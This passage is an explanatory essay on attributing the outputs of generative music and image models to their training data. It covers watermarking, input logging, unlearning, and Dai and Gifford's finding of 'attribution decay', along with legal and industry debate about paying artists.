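The follow-up *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) examined how much of a score is unrelated to the particular output. It split each score into a global part (the training segment's average over all outputs), a group part shared by outputs with similar scores, and a remainder specific to one output. In tests of four music models with six attribution methods and three variants, the global part accounted for between 1.4 and 65 percent of the variance in the scores, compared with 0.2 percent by chance. These figures show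 how much the choice of method matters, though they measure variance in scores and not how money would be divided.

Some music apparently matters to nearly everything a model makes, so subtracting the global part of the scores as an error would discard a real influence. When the researchers removed the 3,000 segments with the highest global scores, a tenth of the training data, the retrained models fitted the outputs worse than after the removal of 3,000 random segments. Han and colleagues say that this influence suits a general payment for training better than a royalty on one output.

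The specific part looks like a better basis for a royalty, but that part depends on how the researchers group the outputs. When they switched between grouping by genre and grouping by scores, 20 to 57 percent of an output's 50 top-scoring segments changed, depending on the method and model. The percentages may not carry over to image generators, because all four models build music piece by piece and the team left diffusion models, which work by removing noise, to future work.

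Sony AI's paper *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* applies unlearning to a diffusion model that generates music. Like Sheng-Yu Wang's slow method, Sony's takes a lot of computation because it changes the model's weights separately for each output. After the Japanese newspaper Nikkei covered the work, the trade publication Complete Music Update (2026) called the gap between the headline and what the paper demonstrates "fairly big". *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026), which proposes a new version of unlearning, reports that existing versions also rely on approximations and are sensitive to their settings.

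### Watermarking the training images

A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by planting a signal in the training data and looking for it later. *ProMark*, by Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues at Adobe Research, Michigan State University and the University of Surrey, does this with invisible watermarks. The researchers divided the training images into groups, for example one per artist, and gave each group a faint pattern encoding 160 bits. They then trained a diffusion model on the marked images, with an extra penalty for losing the watermark. A decoder reads the bits in each image the model generates and credits the group whose watermark matches best.

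On paintings by 23 artists, ProMark identified the right artist 97 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent for CLIP, with or without the 2023 tuning. This test was generous because the researchers put the correct watermark on a held-out painting, added noise, and checked whether the watermark survived when the model removed the noise. A harder test used 10,000 newly generated pictures of ImageNet objects. ProMark's attribution matched the requested object for 87 percent of them, compared with 50 percent for tuned CLIP. With 65,536 groups of Adobe Stock images, ProMark's accuracy on held-out images was 82 percent.

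Asnani and colleagues argue that a watermark demonstrates causation, whereas similarity only suggests it. They are right that a picture the developer never used cannot leave a watermark, so ProMark would not credit the lighthouse photograph that was not in the training set. But their tests do not show what the model would have produced without the credited group. ProMark also returns a name but no amount. If the two interchangeable artists had separate watermarks, the basic version would credit only one of them. Developers must mark the images before training or fine-tuning, and the team has not worked out how to add new groups later.

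Adobe would be an obvious company to try this because it already pays its stock contributors. But the Adobe Stock experiments grouped near-identical templates and icons together, rather than grouping works by contributor. Asnani and colleagues describe rewarding creators as a future opportunity and do not report that Adobe uses the watermarks in its payments.

### Recording what goes in

Kim and colleagues instead record the inputs when a user generates something. Most of them work at Neutune, a company in Seoul, and they tested its own generator, MixAudio. For each instrument part, the user supplies a short recording to set the sound and, optionally, an existing mix for the new part to fit. MixAudio accepts no text and logs every recording, so nobody has to estimate whose music went in.

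The researchers then checked that the inputs affected the output. When they swapped the short recording for another, the new part's similarity in timbre to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, while its similarity to the original fell from 0.92 to 0.64. Swapping the existing mix changed the harmony but barely changed the timbre.

A generator can still reproduce a training track that the user never supplied. The team looked for such cases by searching the training data for matches to 994 generated parts. Three authors listened to the 171 parts that at least one search method had flagged. They found one copy of a recording whose owner was missing from the log. Another 31 parts matched duplicates of the input recording, which had the same owner as the input. There may be more copies, because nobody listened to the parts that the searches didn't flag.

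The log covers only the recordings that a user chose, so a platform would have to pay separately for the other tracks used to train the model. Neutune had licensed its training data in advance. An image generator that works from a written prompt alone has no user-chosen pictures to log.

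## The 2026 finding that many generated images cannot be attributed

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026), Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology report that once a diffusion model has enough training pictures, leaving out any single picture, or everything by any single artist, often produces nearly the same output. This is evidence against most of the payment schemes that researchers have proposed, which assume that each artist or catalogue had an influence worth measuring.

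### Switching off the parts that saw an artist's work

Researchers would normally find out what a generator would have produced without a given artist by training a new one without that artist's pictures. Dai and Gifford avoided this by building a diffusion ensemble, a set of diffusion models that generate images together. Each model trains on a different selection of the pictures, and the ensemble averages the models' predictions at every denoising step. The researchers remove, or "ablate," an artist by switching off every model that trained on the artist's pictures and averaging the others' predictions.

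Removing one artist must not switch off every model trained on another artist's pictures. So each artist gets a code of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every model trained on the artist's pictures, and all codes have the same number of ones. Four models are enough for six artists, with the codes 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. Removing the first artist switches off the first two models, but pictures by each of the other five artists are still in the training data of at least one of the last two. The number of available codes grows very quickly with the number of models. Dai and Gifford's *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), an earlier preprint on the method, describes ensembles of mostly 22 models, which allow up to 705,432 codes.

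The removal is exact for the omitted artist, because none of the remaining models was trained on that artist's work. It also shifts the balance among the other artists. In the example, the share of working models trained on the artist with code 0011 rises from half to all. But these side effects should mostly make the picture change more, so they are unlikely to explain why it hardly changes.

### The counterfactual radius and attribution decay

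For each generated image, Dai and Gifford made every version that results from removing one unit of the training data, always starting from the same random noise. A unit is a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. If y is the original output and yᵢ the version without unit i, the counterfactual radius is

CR(y) = the largest value of d(y, yᵢ) over all units i

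where d measures how much two pictures differ. The radius is therefore the most that any one removal can change the picture. The team measured d both by comparing pixels and by comparing positions in the feature space of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

Dai and Gifford built 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and paintings. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, which they call attribution decay. It followed an inverse power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in data shrinks the radius by about the same factor. The law fits pixel differences well (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit) and OpenCLIP differences more loosely (0.59). The radius shrank even though, when the units are single images, a larger set offers more removals to take the maximum over, which by itself would push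 the radius up.

Dai and Gifford then tested other explanations, and the radius fell with training set size every time:

| Change to the experiment | Training images | Set sizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining from scratch instead of ablation | Handwritten digits | 256 and 1,024 |
| Models that follow text prompts | Celebrity faces | 712 to 162,770 |
| Models that follow category labels | Handwritten digits | 256 to 8,192 |
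| Removing one of 96 random groups each time | Handwritten digits | 256 to 8,192 |
| Equal number of passes over the data | Celebrity faces | 10,627 and 162,770 |

The retraining check used 1,282 separate models, one for each omitted image and two trained on the full sets. It shows that ablation did not create the decay, at least for small sets of digits. In the preprint, Dai and Gifford compared ablation with retraining by counting how often an output's eight most influential training images included any of the eight most similar ones. This happened for 272 of 1,024 outputs with ablation and 283 with retraining, against about 159 expected by chance. The two methods behave alike on average, but this does not show that they produce the same pictures.

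### How far the evidence reaches

The study's best-known figure shows a generated image beside 744 versions of it, each produced with a different artist removed from the training data. The model was trained on only 1,336 pictures, fewer than two per artist.

A model trained on 1,336 artworks also produced the paper's example of an image that does depend on one artist. The image's closest match in the training set was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing all of Campin's work changed the image considerably. An image from a model trained on 50,000 artworks most closely matched a view of Castel Gandolfo by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the image largely unchanged.

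These are the only two ensembles in which the units were artists, and they differ in subject as well as size. The smaller one was trained on MetFaces, a collection of faces from works of art, and the larger one on ArtBench, which also includes landscapes. Some of the drop in the radius may come from the change of subject. The evidence about artists is therefore weaker than the evidence about single images.

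Whether an image is "unattributable" also depends on how small a change counts as no change. A radius of exactly zero was rare even for simple pictures. Dai and Gifford found it for 14 of 3,731 generated digits made only of black and white pixels. For ordinary images, they leave the threshold to whoever applies the test.

Commercial generators train on up to about a billion images, about 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble. If the trend continues, single images matter even less in those generators. In the preprint, Dai and Gifford extrapolated to 100 million images and predicted changes too small to see. But a commercial generator is usually one network trained on every picture, whereas about half the models in an ensemble were not trained on a given picture, and averaging them may dilute its influence. The ensembles produced images of roughly the same quality as single models, but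 only the retraining check, with at most 1,024 digits, tested influence in single networks. The decay plausibly continues at commercial scale, but nobody has measured it there.

Memorised images are a likely exception. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which large generators produced near-identical copies of training images, at a rate of about one in a million. Such copies can still occur even if the average falls with scale.

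### From "nothing changes" to "not responsible"

In MIT's news release about the study, *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai explains that if the output stays the same without a piece of data, "then that piece of data didn't affect the output", and that if this holds for every piece in turn, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. The paper cites the philosopher David Lewis for this idea of cause. Lewis analysed causes by considering what would have happened without them.

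The inference fails when any one of several works would have been enough to produce the output, as with the two artists whose work was interchangeable. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If a training set contains 500 copies of one film poster and each file counts as a separate unit, the radius can be zero for an output that plainly copies the poster.

Dai and Gifford conjecture that the decay occurs because the features a model relies on are spread redundantly across the training set, so other pictures supply them when one is missing. If so, many of the pictures they call unattributable are overdetermined, and a small radius cannot distinguish a painter whose work was irrelevant to an output from one whose work mattered but had substitutes. The conjecture also implies that removing duplicates from a training set could make outputs easier to attribute.

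The same assumption affects their test of attribution by resemblance. They credited each output to the most similar training image, removed that image's unit, regenerated the picture and checked whether the closest match stayed the same. If it did, they counted the credit as false, adjusting for random changes:

false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂

Here p₁ is how often the match remains after removing the matched unit, and p₂ is how often it remains after removing a random one. If p₁ were 60 percent and p₂ were 80 percent, the rate would be 0.75. The rate rose with the size of the training set, almost without interruption in two series of 62 ensembles trained on digits and on pictures of clothing. This is good evidence that the nearest match is often unnecessary for the output, which is a problem for similarity methods like Wang's from 2023. But the poster would also count as a false attribution,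 because the output would still look like it after one copy was removed.

### One artist at a time or 500 chosen images

Wang's 2024 retraining test is compatible with this finding, even though removing the 500 images that unlearning picked did raise the model's loss on the output. Dai and Gifford remove one unit and leave its substitutes in place, while Wang and colleagues, who defined influence in terms of collections of images from the start, remove many of the substitutes together. Removing many can change a good deal even when removing one changes almost nothing, in the same model and for the same picture.

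The choice of images seems to matter more than their number. Wang's team removed about 0.4 percent of the training set, choosing the images separately for each output. Dai and Gifford removed about 1 percent in their check with 96 random groups, and the radius still fell as the set grew. Random groups of digits resemble one another, so the other 95 can presumably supply whatever one group contributes.

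Dai and Gifford do not cite Wang's papers, but they address this kind of test. They note that researchers usually evaluate attribution methods by omitting "large swathes of influential data". They accept that their findings do not rule out attribution to groups, but they expect that refining these methods will probably never make them work for individual images, people or artists.

An artist paid according to how much an output changes without their work would therefore earn close to nothing for most outputs. Payments based on the Shapley value would distribute the whole sum, but in very small shares. If a platform set aside three cents for an image and 500 pictures had contributed equally, each would earn 0.006 cents.

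Removing a group's works is more likely to change an image if those works can replace one another. If an association representing most botanical illustrators withdrew their works, the model would lose the substitutes along with the originals, and a generated orchid might visibly change. Removing a stock library that held a random 1 percent of the training set might change little. Wang's groups of 500 could not simply be paid as groups, because they differ for every output and each may include works belonging to hundreds of owners.

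Even large groups of training images may not get a stable ranking. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) reports experiments that removed large clusters of images from the training data of flow-matching models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. The clusters' rankings varied between models that differed only in their random starting point, so a group's royalty could depend partly on chance in one training run.

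Work on the influence of single images has continued. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) still defines influence by the removal of one training sample, but measures the change in the model's predictions on noisy versions of the output. This might detect influences too small to see in the finished picture, though it is unclear whether they could be a basis for payments. In May 2026, researchers at Sony AI wrote in *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* that current methods are not reliable enough for real-world use.

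### Reactions from lawyers, artists and the image trade

Some press coverage went further than the experiments. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* says this is impossible to prove, even when an output looks exactly like an artist's work. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gives the example of a generator that might still make something like a Picasso after all of Picasso's work is removed. In a Computerworld article quoted by MIT News, Taryn Plumb wrote that a model could still reproduce an image or style after developers removed individual artworks, or photographs of certain people, from its training data.

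Dai and Gifford did not test whether a model can still imitate a particular artist; their text-prompted models drew celebrity faces. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (The Art Newspaper, 2026), the artist and columnist Sarp Kerem Yavuz reports asking Dai about removing all of David Hockney's work from the training data. Dai called such scenarios speculative, but thought a model might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* if parodies or glimpses of the painting remained. Hockney's painting would then still have shaped the output indirectly.

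Gifford thinks the finding bears on whether outputs are derivative works. In MIT's release, Gifford calls the models "creative" and says the result raises questions about fair use, copyright in the outputs and how authors get compensated. Gifford also wants companies to adopt the method to show that they are not making derivatives of individual people's work. A company could keep generating pictures until one had a small enough radius.

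Dai and Gifford connect this to copyright law, where someone who alleges copying usually has to show that the accused had access to the work. They suggest that an unattributable output "ostensibly" refutes access. They cite a guide to clean-room procedures, in which engineers who have never seen a rival's code write their own version. Each ablated ensemble is like those engineers in that it has not seen a particular artist's work. But the company's actual generator did train on that work, and ablation shows only that the output could be produced without it.

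Yavuz accepts the finding about outputs, and compares accusing every user of an image generator to accusing a stranger on a beach of building a sandcastle with your sand. But Yavuz does not think the finding excuses the company that gathered the sand, because the results "do not exonerate the training process itself". Dai conceded part of this, telling Yavuz that the model would not exist if every artist joined a lawsuit and withdrew their work. Dai also found it "sort of ironic" that, if training counts as infringement, more training makes the output less infringing.

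James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, says in the release that if attribution worked, a court could use it to tell whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. He sees the paper as a reason to think that attribution "will fail for interesting models" and that courts and technologists will therefore need other ways to assess copying.

One candidate comes from work on language models. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract in outputs. They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely under current law. Lemley has represented defendants in such cases, including the artists' lawsuit against Stability AI. For images, the test could cover the reproduced poster, which removing single files would miss, but it would do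 little for an illustrator whose work slightly shaped many pictures.

Paul Melcher, who has worked in image licensing for more than twenty years, objects to Gifford's idea of an obligation. In Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, he complains that the researchers present untraceable output as a compliance achievement, and adds: "We know which side they're on." But he accepts the experiments and advises creators to stop basing their cases on resemblance. He thinks they should argue instead that generated images have destroyed the market for licences, which would require evidence from sales records and economists.

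Melcher also concludes that any usable record has to exist before training, as lists of the images used, signed licences and credentials attached to the files. Melcher argues that no tool can recover the link between a generated image and its training images afterwards, because a trained model does not contain it. That goes further than the paper, which leaves open the possibility of attribution to groups. Records made in advance would show whose work a company used, and so whom to pay for training, but not how much any work contributed to a particular picture.
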